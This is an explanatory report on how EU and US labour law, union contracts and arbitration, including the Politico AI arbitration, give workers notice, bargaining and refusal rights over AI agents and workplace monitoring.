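The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further, but only for people who work through digital platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to obtain human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

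The directive's consultation rules would be especially useful to employees who have to work with AI agents. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially change their use. A substantial change in how a platform uses its existing software can therefore reopen the consultation. The representatives can call in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate.

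The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee these systems the authority to override automated decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising them for doing their job. A dispatcher who reverses an algorithm's decisions about delivery riders therefore has clearer protection than a personnel manager who oversees a high-risk system under the AI Act. There seems to be little reason for the protection to depend on whether the employer is a platform.

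The directive covers only systems that manage or monitor workers. If a courier has to use an AI agent to write messages to customers, the directive may not apply unless the agent also tracks or evaluates the courier.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend similar rules to ordinary employees. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote on 30 November, in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, that Commission executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission had apparently not adopted it by 5 December, so people outside the Commission could not yet be sure what the chapter would require.

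The European Commission's July consultation on the Quality Jobs Act set out only general aims, which were to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). In August, Angene noted in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose a single directive or several laws.

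The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding legislation based on a principle it calls "human in control". In July it complained that the Commission too often listed guidance and other non-binding measures as options, according to a statement published by industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions. ETUC (2026) cites a Eurobarometer survey in which 62% of respondents knew that their employer used digital technologies to manage their activities, but only 18% had received a detailed explanation. These figures support the demand for more information, but they don't show how much influence workers should have over the technology.

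The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano propose more specific rules. Employers would have to assess a system's risks before introducing it and throughout its use, and suspend it if it proved harmful. They would remain responsible for software they bought, and unions would be able to bargain over its introduction and design. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that data protection law is not enough, because a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets. They also point out that workers may have to meet higher targets because AI supposedly makes them faster, while spending much of their time correcting its mistakes.

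Employers oppose new obligations. BusinessEurope (2026), the main EU employers' federation, lists ten existing laws that already govern AI at work and asks the Commission to explain them in one place. It says further requirements would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap with other regions. It also rejects the Platform Work Directive as a model because lawmakers designed it for "a very specific type of companies". In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök explains that the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise also asks for simpler rules and respect for national labour market models.

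BusinessEurope is right that a small company may struggle to work out which of the ten laws applies to its new software, but a single guide would not fill the gaps between them. The AI Act entitles workers to notice but not consultation, the general directive requires consultation only on substantial changes, and the Platform Work Directive does not cover most employees. Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, also notes that the AI Act places fewer duties on employers who use high-risk systems than on the companies that provide them.

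In December 2025, the European Parliament asked for a directive on algorithmic management that would cover transparency, human oversight and consultation. Even if the Commission proposes one, Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text, and member states will then need time to write it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. A French CSE that wants to be consulted about a payment agent next spring will have to rely on Article L. 2312-8.

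## Bargaining duties and group refusal under United States labour law

American employees who want a say over an AI agent usually need a union. If a private employer's staff have chosen a union, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires the employer to bargain with that union in good faith before changing pay, hours or working conditions. The Act also protects employees without a union when they act together. This protection matters to far more people, since only about 10% of American workers are union members, according to *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, a labour advocate's statement to a House subcommittee. Neither right covers supervisors, and public employees come under separate laws.

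The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, decides disputes under the Act. It has apparently not yet ruled on whether an employer must bargain before introducing AI, so the answer has to come from older cases about contractors, cameras and closures.

### Which changes the employer must bargain over

Employers and unions must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. In *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979), a case about canteen prices, the Supreme Court extended this to matters "germane to the working environment" that are not at the core of the owner's control over the business. Under *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), an employer that changes a mandatory subject without bargaining breaks the law even if it meant no harm.

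The change must also be significant. In *Rust Craft Broadcasting* (1976), the board allowed an employer to replace handwritten time records with a time clock without bargaining, because the clock only enforced an existing rule more reliably. A company that replaces an accounts clerk's payment screen with an agent will argue that the clerk still pays invoices and merely has a better tool. That argument is much weaker if she must now approve 300 payments an hour, or if her manager marks her down for logging in too rarely. Those changes affect her workload and the grounds for disciplining her, and the employer has to bargain over both.

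Unions' clearest precedents concern monitoring. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), after an employee found a hidden camera in a washroom air vent, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) held that the company had to bargain over installing such cameras. The same rule should apply to an AI agent that logs how long a clerk takes over each payment. Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chair who now advises employers, says in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026) that the employer must bargain over how the data is used as well as its collection. If software times a driver's delivery stops, for instance, the union can negotiate over whether a long stop may lead to discipline.

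The union for technology staff at the New York Times filed an unfair labour practice charge with the board in May, along with two contract grievances, over the use of AI to monitor its members' performance, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026). Benjamin Harnett, a union representative, said the software gave "a skewed, inaccurate picture" of their work. A charge is only an accusation, and the board's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, may decline to pursue it.

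Once the parties are bargaining, the union can demand information relevant to the subject. For the payment agent, that could include its logs, approval settings and error rate, but the employer may ask for safeguards if they involve the vendor's trade secrets. Kaplan has not seen technical experts at the bargaining table, and thinks the vendor's documents are more useful than a witness who works there. Unlike a German works council, an American union normally must pay for its own expert.

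### When the agent replaces people

If the company wants to dismiss clerks because the agent can do their work, the law distinguishes between bargaining over the decision and bargaining over its effects. Decision bargaining concerns whether to replace the clerks at all, while effects bargaining covers severance pay, transfers and the order of layoffs if they are replaced.

In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor to save money. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer should have bargained over the decision. The contractor's staff did the same work in the same plant, so the company's basic operation had not changed, and labour costs were a problem that negotiation might have solved.

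The Court reached the opposite result in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed its 35 employees there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to close part of its business, since the union had no control over what the nursing home paid. The company still had to bargain over the effects of that decision, early enough for the talks to be meaningful.

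The Court expressly left open, in a footnote, whether employers must bargain over automation. The board had already required such bargaining in two early cases about printing plants, where the nature of the work stayed the same. In *Regal Cinemas v. NLRB* (2003), a cinema chain argued that new technology had made its projectionists unnecessary. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., noted that the equipment had been in place for years before the layoffs. It concluded that the company simply wanted to cut labour costs and should therefore have bargained.

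If a company buys an agent, dismisses fifteen of its twenty accounts clerks and keeps paying the same invoices, its case looks much like Fibreboard. The case is closer to First National if the company uses AI to develop a new product, even if some jobs disappear. Many cases will have elements of both. The finance director will say that the agent closes the books faster and that every competitor has one, and the union will have trouble showing that wages were the real reason, because the company holds the documents.

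The low cost of agents may create another difficulty for unions. In *Dubuque Packing* (1991), a case about moving work to another plant, the board held that an employer need not bargain over the decision if the union could not have offered enough savings to change it. If the board applied this test to AI, the company could argue that no realistic pay cut would match an agent that costs a fraction of a clerk's salary. Employers would then be least likely to have to bargain over the decision when agents threatened the most jobs. The union could still negotiate over severance, but with little bargaining power, because the company would already have made its decision.

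The actors' union SAG-AFTRA raised the *Fibreboard* question in May 2025, when it filed a charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games. Fisher Phillips' *The Dark Side of Labor Law* reports the union's claim that the company used an AI-generated Darth Vader voice in the video game Fortnite, replacing union voice actors without bargaining. Some unions have since withdrawn novel charges because they fear President Trump's appointees to the board would set an unfavourable precedent.

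### Impasse and what the board can order

The duty to bargain does not require either side to agree. If the two sides have negotiated in good faith and further talks would be pointless, they are at an impasse, and the employer may put its final offer into effect. It may not impose harsher terms than it proposed. During negotiations for a whole contract, the impasse must generally cover the entire contract, so the employer cannot introduce an AI agent just because talks about the agent have deadlocked. Unlike in Germany, no conciliation committee settles the dispute, so the employer can eventually decide for itself.

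A union has a stronger position on any matter that its current contract settles. In May 2026 the board ruled against three Texas symphony orchestras that bargained as one employer. They had changed the terms on wages and emergencies in their agreement with the musicians' union. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the union did not even have to discuss the change. If the clerk's contract requires human approval of every payment, the company must therefore keep that term until the contract expires, unless the union agrees to drop it.

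An employer that introduces the agent without bargaining risks an order to withdraw it, negotiate, and pay employees what they lost. In *Fibreboard*, the Court upheld an order to reinstate the maintenance workers with back pay. An employer that failed to bargain only over effects typically owes much less, with a minimum of two weeks' pay. The board cannot impose fines, but in *Thryv* (2022) it began ordering compensation for other direct or foreseeable losses, such as late fees on a dismissed worker's credit card. Two federal appeals courts have rejected these awards and one has upheld them, according to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026).

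The remedies have some large gaps. In *Anheuser-Busch* (2007), the board found that a brewery should have bargained over hidden cameras but left in place the discipline of employees whose misconduct the cameras had recorded. An employer might likewise be able to use an agent's logs to discipline a clerk, even if it should have bargained over the agent. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the board also declined to make employers who refuse to bargain while contesting a union's election victory compensate their workers. A newly unionised accounts department may have to work with the agent throughout that litigation and receive no compensation for the lost chance to negotiate.

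Cases also take a long time. Steffens told Congress that the board had a backlog of more than 15,000 cases and that the median wait between a worker's complaint and formal charges had passed 400 days. After a year or more, the company can argue that restoring its old payment system would be unduly burdensome. *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026) reports that the number of cases awaiting a decision in regional offices has halved under the current general counsel, Crystal Carey. But *Glitches in New NLRB Docketing System Lead to Case Dismissals* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that some union lawyers complained in April that regional offices were throwing out charges on technicalities.

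### What the union may already have given away

Most union contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists what the company may decide alone. If the clerk's contract, signed in 2022, lets management "introduce new methods and equipment", the company will say that the union has already bargained over the agent and agreed to leave the decision to management.

The outcome may depend on which of two tests applies. Under the "clear and unmistakable waiver" test, the parties must "unequivocally and specifically express their mutual intention" to let the employer act alone (quoted in Proskauer, *NLRB Returns to Exacting Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Standard for Contractual Waiver*, 2024). A clause about equipment that mentions neither AI nor monitoring would probably fail this test. The "contract coverage" test requires only that the change fall within the "compass or scope" of the contract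 (CDF Labor Law, 2024). An agent is plausibly a new method, so the employer could well win under this test.

The board followed the waiver test for decades, replaced it with contract coverage in *MV Transportation* (2019), and restored it in *Endurance Environmental Solutions* in December 2024, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*. *Endurance* concerned cameras in a fleet of 400 trucks. According to Ogletree, Kaplan, then a board member, dissented partly because members of the union's bargaining unit drove only five or six of the trucks.

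The NLRB's main argument in *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*, its announcement of the 2019 ruling, was that contract coverage encourages the two sides to foresee problems and settle them in the contract. This argument is reasonable for shift patterns or parking, which negotiators can foresee. It is much less convincing for an AI agent that pays invoices under a clerk's login, because a union that agreed to "new equipment" in 2022 can hardly have had such an agent in mind.

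The stricter waiver test still appears to apply in early December 2026, but it may not last. On 7 August the Senate confirmed a third Republican to the board, which by tradition needs three votes to overrule a precedent. Later that month Carey asked the board to return to *MV Transportation*, and LRI Online's *Carey’s NLRB Memo 26-04 Roadmap* (2026) notes that she had already made this argument in a pending case, *HPC Industrial Group*. The new majority overruled a precedent for the first time on 23 September, but Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the ruling concerned discipline for outbursts during protected activity, not waivers. Jackson Lewis (2026) reminded employers that existing precedents bind them until the board changes them. Taft expects the board to abandon *Endurance* and says such reversals will come case by case over one to two years.

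Some employers can already get the looser test by appealing. Any employer that loses before the board may appeal to the federal appeals court in D.C., which by 2019 had applied contract coverage for more than 25 years. In 2016 that court sanctioned the board for still arguing for the waiver test. Kaplan still warns employers against relying on a general management-rights clause, and says most of the contracts he has seen do not mention AI. He adds that even an employer with express permission to introduce AI must bargain over its effects, though the D.C. court has held that a clause covering a decision can also cover its effects.

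### Acting together without a union

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), a company had dismissed seven machinists for going home on a freezing morning when the furnace in their workshop had broken down. The Supreme Court held that the walkout was protected even though the men had no union and had made no specific demand before they left, and that it did not matter whether leaving was a sensible response.

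That makes a walkout over an agent much easier to justify than an individual refusal under safety law. The clerks do not have to prove that the agent endangers anyone, or even that they are right about its faults, as long as they are protesting about their working conditions. They can also circulate a petition, as Meta employees did over computer tracking, or hand out leaflets in the break room. The Supreme Court protected such leaflets in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), even when they dealt with political issues that affect employees generally.

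Employees who strike over working conditions can still lose their jobs. Their employer may not dismiss them for striking, but since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) it has been able to hire permanent replacements and take strikers back only when jobs open up. A strike also puts less pressure on an employer if an AI agent can do most of the work. Unionised employees face further restrictions. Most union contracts ban strikes while they are in force, and a group that bypasses its union to bargain separately loses legal protection.

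Legal protection also depends on what the workers' protest is about. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), television technicians in a contract dispute distributed handbills that attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. The clerks could likewise be dismissed for a leaflet telling customers that the company's agent pays the wrong suppliers. They would be safer writing that managers blame them for the agent's mistakes and give them no time to catch those mistakes.

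A lone complaint is generally not protected. Under the board's *Meyers Industries* decisions of the 1980s, an employee must act with others, on their behalf, or to start group action to be protected. A clerk who writes to her manager that she dislikes the agent does not meet this test, but she probably does if she emails her colleagues to suggest that they all ask for more checking time. The board currently decides such questions by weighing all the evidence, under *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), but an appeals court has vacated part of that decision and Carey wants the board to reconsider it.

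### The trap of refusing only the agent

Suppose the clerks, not wanting to lose a day's pay or leave suppliers waiting, stay at their desks and pay every invoice by hand. This is probably much less safe for them than a walkout. The board and the courts treat employees who stay at work but refuse part of it as being on a partial strike, which the Act does not protect, so the employer may dismiss them.

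In *Elk Lumber* (1950), a company cut the pay of men who loaded railway cars, and they responded by loading fewer cars. The board upheld their dismissal because employees may not stay on the payroll while setting their own terms. In *NLRB v. Montgomery Ward* (1946), an appeals court had taken the same view of mail-order workers who refused to handle orders from a plant on strike but carried on with their other work. The clerks' position is similar, so their refusal may be unprotected too. Using the agent but working slowly in protest would not help them, since a slowdown is also unprotected.

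The clerks could reply that they are doing the whole job and refusing only one method. The *Elk Lumber* workers did less work than their employer wanted, whereas these clerks would still pay every invoice. The distinction is fair, and no case seems to have tested it on an AI agent. But the employer also decides how staff do their work, and the Board would be making a considerable exception to the rule if it let employees reject a required method while drawing full pay.

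The clerks might also rely on *Polytech* (1972), in which the board presumed that a single group refusal to work overtime was protected. The case offers them limited support, because employees who refuse overtime stop work altogether for those hours, while the clerks would be choosing among tasks during their normal shift. They would have a better argument if the employer had described the agent as optional, because they would not have refused an assignment.

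Unionised clerks could also argue that the company introduced the agent without bargaining, so by refusing to use it they are only keeping to terms the company had no right to change. But if the board later found that a management-rights clause covered the agent, the clerks would have refused a valid order. Using the agent under protest while the union files a charge is safer.

Critics of the partial-strike rule can point out that it favours the more disruptive protest. Clerks who walk out completely, leaving every invoice unpaid, may be protected, while those who keep the business running by paying invoices manually may be fired. Employers can fairly answer that partial strikers, unlike full strikers, still collect their wages. Under the rule, clerks without a union who want to refuse are better off asking together for an exemption and, if the company says no, leaving work completely. The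 Act also does not protect a series of short walkouts over the same demand, so they cannot walk out every time the agent starts.

### One refusal that relied on a contract

*NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984) allows one employee's refusal to count as group action. James Brown drove a rubbish truck in Michigan. One Saturday, a colleague who was struggling with his truck's brakes nearly hit Brown's truck. The following Monday, Brown's truck needed repairs, and a supervisor told him to drive the one with the bad brakes. He refused and was fired. His union contract said the company would not require employees to drive unsafe vehicles, but Brown did not mention it when he refused.

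The Supreme Court held, five to four, that his refusal was concerted because employees had won the contract right by acting together, and a worker who honestly and reasonably invokes such a right continues that effort. He does not have to cite the clause, as long as it is reasonably clear what he is relying on. The dissenting justices objected that an individual does not act in concert merely because a contract covers his complaint.

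Like Brown, Kenneth Prill, the driver in *Meyers Industries*, refused to drive a vehicle with bad brakes, but he had no union contract. He also reported the vehicle to the state authorities. The board held that he had acted alone and that the Act did not protect him, and an appeals court upheld that result.

A clerk could use the *City Disposal* rule if her contract said that no employee has to approve a payment without time to check it. If an AI agent sent her 300 payments an hour and she stopped approving them, her refusal would be concerted even if all her colleagues kept working. The clause should also help her answer a charge that she was on a partial strike, because the company would have agreed that she did not have to do that work. But the Court did not decide that every such refusal is protected. It noted that an employer can negotiate limits on how employees invoke their rights,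 and a contract might require her to comply first and complain to an arbitrator afterwards. The union can also take the employer to arbitration, as Politico's union did over AI.

### Bills on notice and bargaining

Members of Congress reintroduced the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act in March 2025. The bill would change several of the rules above, though it is not specifically about AI. It would ban the permanent replacement of strikers and allow fines against employers. A strike would also no longer lose protection because of its "scope" or "intermittence", so the clerks who refused only the agent would have a strong argument that they were protected. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law before then. Steffens urged Congress to adopt it and a bill on bargaining rights for public employees.

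Other proposals and laws provide information instead of bargaining power. In November 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. California's legislature went further with SB 7, which would have required employers to give written notice at least 30 days before using automated systems for decisions such as discipline or dismissal, and to provide some human review. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice rules would cover even innocuous tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions on hiring, promotion or discipline. Steffens lists New York, Connecticut and Delaware as states that require notice of electronic monitoring.

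Washington state law lists "the use of technology" among the matters over which state agencies do not bargain. A bill, HB 1622, would have required public employers to negotiate over AI that affects working conditions. The state's House of Representatives passed it in March 2025, but it did not become law that year.

Steffens argues that employees cannot contest systems they do not know about, and that federal law does not require employers to disclose monitoring. Walton (2026), a partner at a management-side law firm, told a House committee in *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace* that AI monitoring is compatible with the right to organise if employers explain its purpose, train managers to recognise protected activity and do not target organisers. He also advised employers to involve staff voluntarily, and warned that those who don't "will lose good employees". That risk is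 a weak incentive when jobs are scarce, and employees cannot enforce voluntary involvement if their employer changes its mind.

Putting employee representatives on a company's AI committee, which Walton praised as good practice, carries a legal risk. Section 8(a)(2) of the Act forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation. In *Electromation* (1992), the board applied that ban to committees that a non-union company had set up to discuss pay, attendance and other working conditions with employees. A committee that only collects ideas about the payment agent is probably lawful. But if its members negotiate with management over how many payments a clerk must approve in an hour, the company may have created an illegal substitute for a union.

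## Union contract clauses on AI and how they are enforced

A union contract can give American employees rights over AI that no statute gives them, including a right not to use it. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a union of journalists and other media workers, says between 85 and 90 of its contracts have explicit AI terms, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). An earlier NewsGuild article, *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, put the number at "more than two dozen". Other trades also negotiate over technology, and *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) collects clauses on all kinds of workplace technology from more than 175 US agreements. The wording of a clause matters because an employer that dislikes it will look for a way to avoid being covered by it.

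### A right not to use AI

A clause that forbids the employer to require AI gives the strongest protection to a worker who wants to refuse it. Journalists at Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, have a clause under which they cannot be required to use AI to complete their work, according to posts by NewsGuild (2025). The best-known example is the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios. Under two of its rules, summarised in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), studios could not require writers to use AI, and AI-generated text could not reduce a writer's credit or pay. The first rule covered only programs that generate script material, so a studio could still require a writer to use a program that checks scripts for plagiarism. The agreement ran for three years, so its AI terms came up for renewal in 2026.

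This kind of clause applies only when an employer orders workers to use AI, so an employer can avoid it by rewarding AI use instead, or by measuring something that is hard to achieve without AI. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman feared falling behind in page views, which managers track, if they kept their names off AI-generated stories, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). An accounts clerk with a right not to use a payment agent would have the same problem if her bonus depended on invoices per hour. The clause would protect her much better if it also stopped managers from counting her refusal against her in reviews.

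A ban on forcing employees to use AI also leaves the employer free to run AI on their finished work. The Statesman's owner, the newspaper chain McClatchy, uses a "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's Claude, to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. Reporters at its Sacramento Bee, whose contract has AI terms, withhold their bylines from these versions. The Bee credits an editor instead and notes that AI assisted. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, keeps the reporter's byline. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, has said the company will use a reporter's byline on AI-generated content wherever a contract doesn't prohibit it.

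Staff at the online magazine Slate may remove their byline from AI-related work they feel would compromise editorial integrity, according to WGA East (2026), the eastern branch of the Writers Guild. An accounting clerk's name similarly appears beside every payment an AI agent makes under her login. Her union could ask for the agent to have its own account, so that the ledger shows which payments were hers and which were the agent's.

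### Notice and bargaining

A notice clause requires the employer to tell the union before introducing an AI tool, and usually to bargain as well. It can add to the statutory duty to bargain by setting a deadline and establishing in advance that AI is subject to negotiation. ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, must notify its union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, Axios reports. The University of California's IT staff also won the right to bargain over the introduction of AI tools, according to *University of California IT employees form biggest tech worker union*.

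These clauses take effect under different conditions. Slate must give notice and details before it introduces any generative AI tool "in an editorial capacity", so tools used only in other departments, such as accounts, are not covered. FT Specialist, part of the Financial Times, must discuss any "new technology" with its union, whether or not it uses AI, but Nieman Lab reports that the union can bargain only over the effects. At the political news site Politico, the duty depends on how much a tool changes people's jobs. An employer bound by such a threshold can decide on its own that a tool falls below it and not notify the union, leaving the union to discover the tool itself.

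An employer can also call the tool a test. Staff at McClatchy's News Tribune in Tacoma discovered that somebody had used AI to rewrite a local story and had published the new version on the paper's website. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) quotes Kristine Sherred, a reporter and union official there, as saying "It was a test" and reports that nobody had informed the staff, according to her. By April 2026, unions at several McClatchy papers had filed grievances alleging that the company's content scaling agent broke clauses requiring advance notice of major technological changes. McClatchy could reply that a tool for summarising articles is not a major change.

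### Human review

Some contracts require a person to check what AI produces. In negotiations with its Pacific Northwest papers, McClatchy crossed out a sentence that would have required human direction and editorial review for any content "created by Generative AI". It suggested adding "substantially" before "created", so the company could argue that an AI-written summary at the top of a reporter's article needs no review because a person wrote most of the page.

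Employers often prefer to make this promise in a policy rather than a contract. The New York Times' editorial principles forbid generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, but its managers have resisted putting the rule in a contract because they want flexibility as the technology changes. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told CJR that it was too soon to commit to things in a multiyear contract. This objection is fair when a clause names particular products or bans a technique. Even union negotiators at McClatchy worried that a ban on deepfakes might also prohibit a simulation of a flood. The objection is less persuasive against a rule that the Times already follows and advertises. A contract would make the rule enforceable, since an employer can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes.

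A clause requiring "human oversight" can also fail after the employer signs it, because the term is vague. It may mean that a clerk compares each invoice with its payment, or that she releases a batch of 300 payments with one click. Unless the contract says what the reviewer must see and how much time she gets, the employer can comply by having her approve whole batches at once.

### Monitoring, blame and job losses

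Katie Malone, who writes an AI newsletter for the news site Technical.ly, reports that Kresge also found limits on surveillance and guarantees that employees will not take the blame for errors caused by automated systems.

Surveillance clauses usually restrict what a manager may do with the data. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS, for example, bars UPS from dismissing a driver solely because of data from GPS or a successor system, unless the driver was dishonest. The word "solely" leaves UPS a way around the clause, since a supervisor who sees something odd in the data can ride along the next day and write down what she observes. A clerk's employer could similarly use an AI agent's log to decide whose work to inspect.

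A no-blame clause protects workers from discipline for an AI system's mistakes. If an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, the employer will probably say it is punishing the clerk for failing to notice the error. A union can prepare for this argument by writing the clause to protect her unless she had enough time and information to catch the mistake. Training clauses also help, because an employer that never taught her what to look for will struggle to show that she was careless. The no-blame clause covers discipline and does not determine who bears the lost money.

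Whether a job protection clause applies can depend on why the job disappeared. The contract at Future, a magazine publisher, grants "protection from layoffs due to AI", according to Digiday. An employer can avoid this clause by attributing layoffs to falling revenue, which most publishers can do truthfully, or by not replacing people who resign. The New Republic's contract addresses the second method by barring the use of AI to fill vacant positions. It also bars using AI to lay anyone off or reduce guild members' pay. Other newsroom contracts allow job cuts but require transfers with training, or extra severance pay.

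The weakest common clause sets up a joint committee. Technology staff at the New York Times struck for eight days and won, among other things, a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The committee must meet twice a year if the union asks. Management can comply by attending and listening, and a vendor may update an agent several times between meetings. The committee may still help the union learn about a tool early enough to use a stronger clause.

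### How a union enforces a clause

When an employer breaks a clause on AI, the union normally files a grievance, a written complaint that names the clause and the remedy it wants. Managers and union officials discuss it, usually at two or three levels of seniority. If they can't settle it, the union can demand arbitration. The two sides choose a private arbitrator, who hears witnesses, interprets the contract and issues a binding award. Since *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel* (1960), courts have upheld awards as long as they draw on the contract, even when a judge would have read it differently. The NewsGuild described the Politico award as an important precedent, but an arbitrator interpreting a different contract may disagree with it.

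The union controls the grievance procedure and may decline to take a weak case to arbitration, as long as it acts fairly and in good faith. Arbitrators generally expect employees to obey an order and file a grievance afterwards, unless the order is dangerous or illegal. A clerk who refuses to run an AI agent because the company gave no notice therefore risks discipline for insubordination, even if the union later proves her claim. A clause that lets her decline to use the agent gives her more protection, but she should still ask the union before she refuses.

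An arbitrator can reverse a dismissal. The Washington Post fired the columnist Karen Attiah in September 2025 over social media posts about the death of the activist Charlie Kirk. About 11 months later, an arbitrator found that the paper lacked "good and sufficient cause", the standard in the union's contract, and ordered it to reinstate her with back pay, according to Fortune (2026). The case did not involve AI, but a clerk dismissed for an AI agent's mistake would use the same procedure and might wait as long.

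Delay is a greater problem when the union wants to stop the use of an AI agent. A court can order an employer to stop using the agent until the arbitrator decides, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the award would otherwise come too late to be effective. Most employers can keep using the agent while the grievance proceeds.

### The Politico arbitration

The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affected job duties or could lead to layoffs. Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* quotes a separate clause on AI used to "supplement or assist" in newsgathering, including the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance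 of information". Such use had to meet Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

In August 2024, Politico published AI-generated "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage without telling the guild beforehand. Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly* reports that one post misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother and disappeared without a correction. The guild filed its first grievances that month. Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate in October.

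The second tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). It wrote policy reports for Politico's premium subscribers from the journalists' published work. *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports that a staff member asked the tool what the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers were lobbying Congress about, and it supplied an agenda for each, though neither group exists. Another of the tool's reports treated the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling, as something that might still happen, although Politico itself had broken that story in 2022.

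According to union members interviewed in *AI in Court* (Reiber, 2025), management first said that the summaries "were just transcripts" and did not affect anyone's job because reporters don't transcribe. It compared the Report-Builder to a search engine for Politico's existing reporting. It also said that subscribers had asked for such a product, that it was still in beta, and that the product team had corrected some of the errors journalists reported.

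At the hearing on 11 July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued that newsroom standards did not apply to the Report-Builder because it sat "outside the newsroom". Politico's product and engineering teams had built it, he said, and no editor reviewed its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). Asked about the reports' quality, Schatz said, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article" (quoted by MediaPost).

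This defence is partly reasonable, since a tool that repackages published articles is arguably not gathering news, and a company does not normally bargain with its journalists over everything its engineers build. But the clause covered the "organization" of information, and the reports carried Politico's brand and cited journalists' work by name. The claim that a tool escapes editorial standards because no editor checks it is also circular, because the contract required a human check. If the argument had succeeded, the company could have avoided the clause by assigning each new tool to its engineers.

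The arbitrator ruled for the guild on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had given neither notice nor a chance to bargain over either tool, and that both lacked the required human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico had published the summaries prominently without editing them and had left factual errors uncorrected. The Report-Builder made "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. The arbitrator wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match human work in accuracy and reliability, so his criticism covers only these two unsupervised products.

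Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also said that AI products were already changing how people found news and that the company had to "adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

The two sides then negotiated over the remedy for almost six months. On 22 May 2026, the guild announced that Politico "will shut down" the Report-Builder and never revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). That wording suggests that subscribers could still use the Report-Builder half a year after the arbitrator found that it broke the contract. Live Summaries had first appeared 15 months before the award and 21 months before the settlement, and the latter is more than ten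 times the 60 days' notice that Politico had failed to give. The Report-Builder had first appeared about eight months before the award and fourteen months before the settlement.

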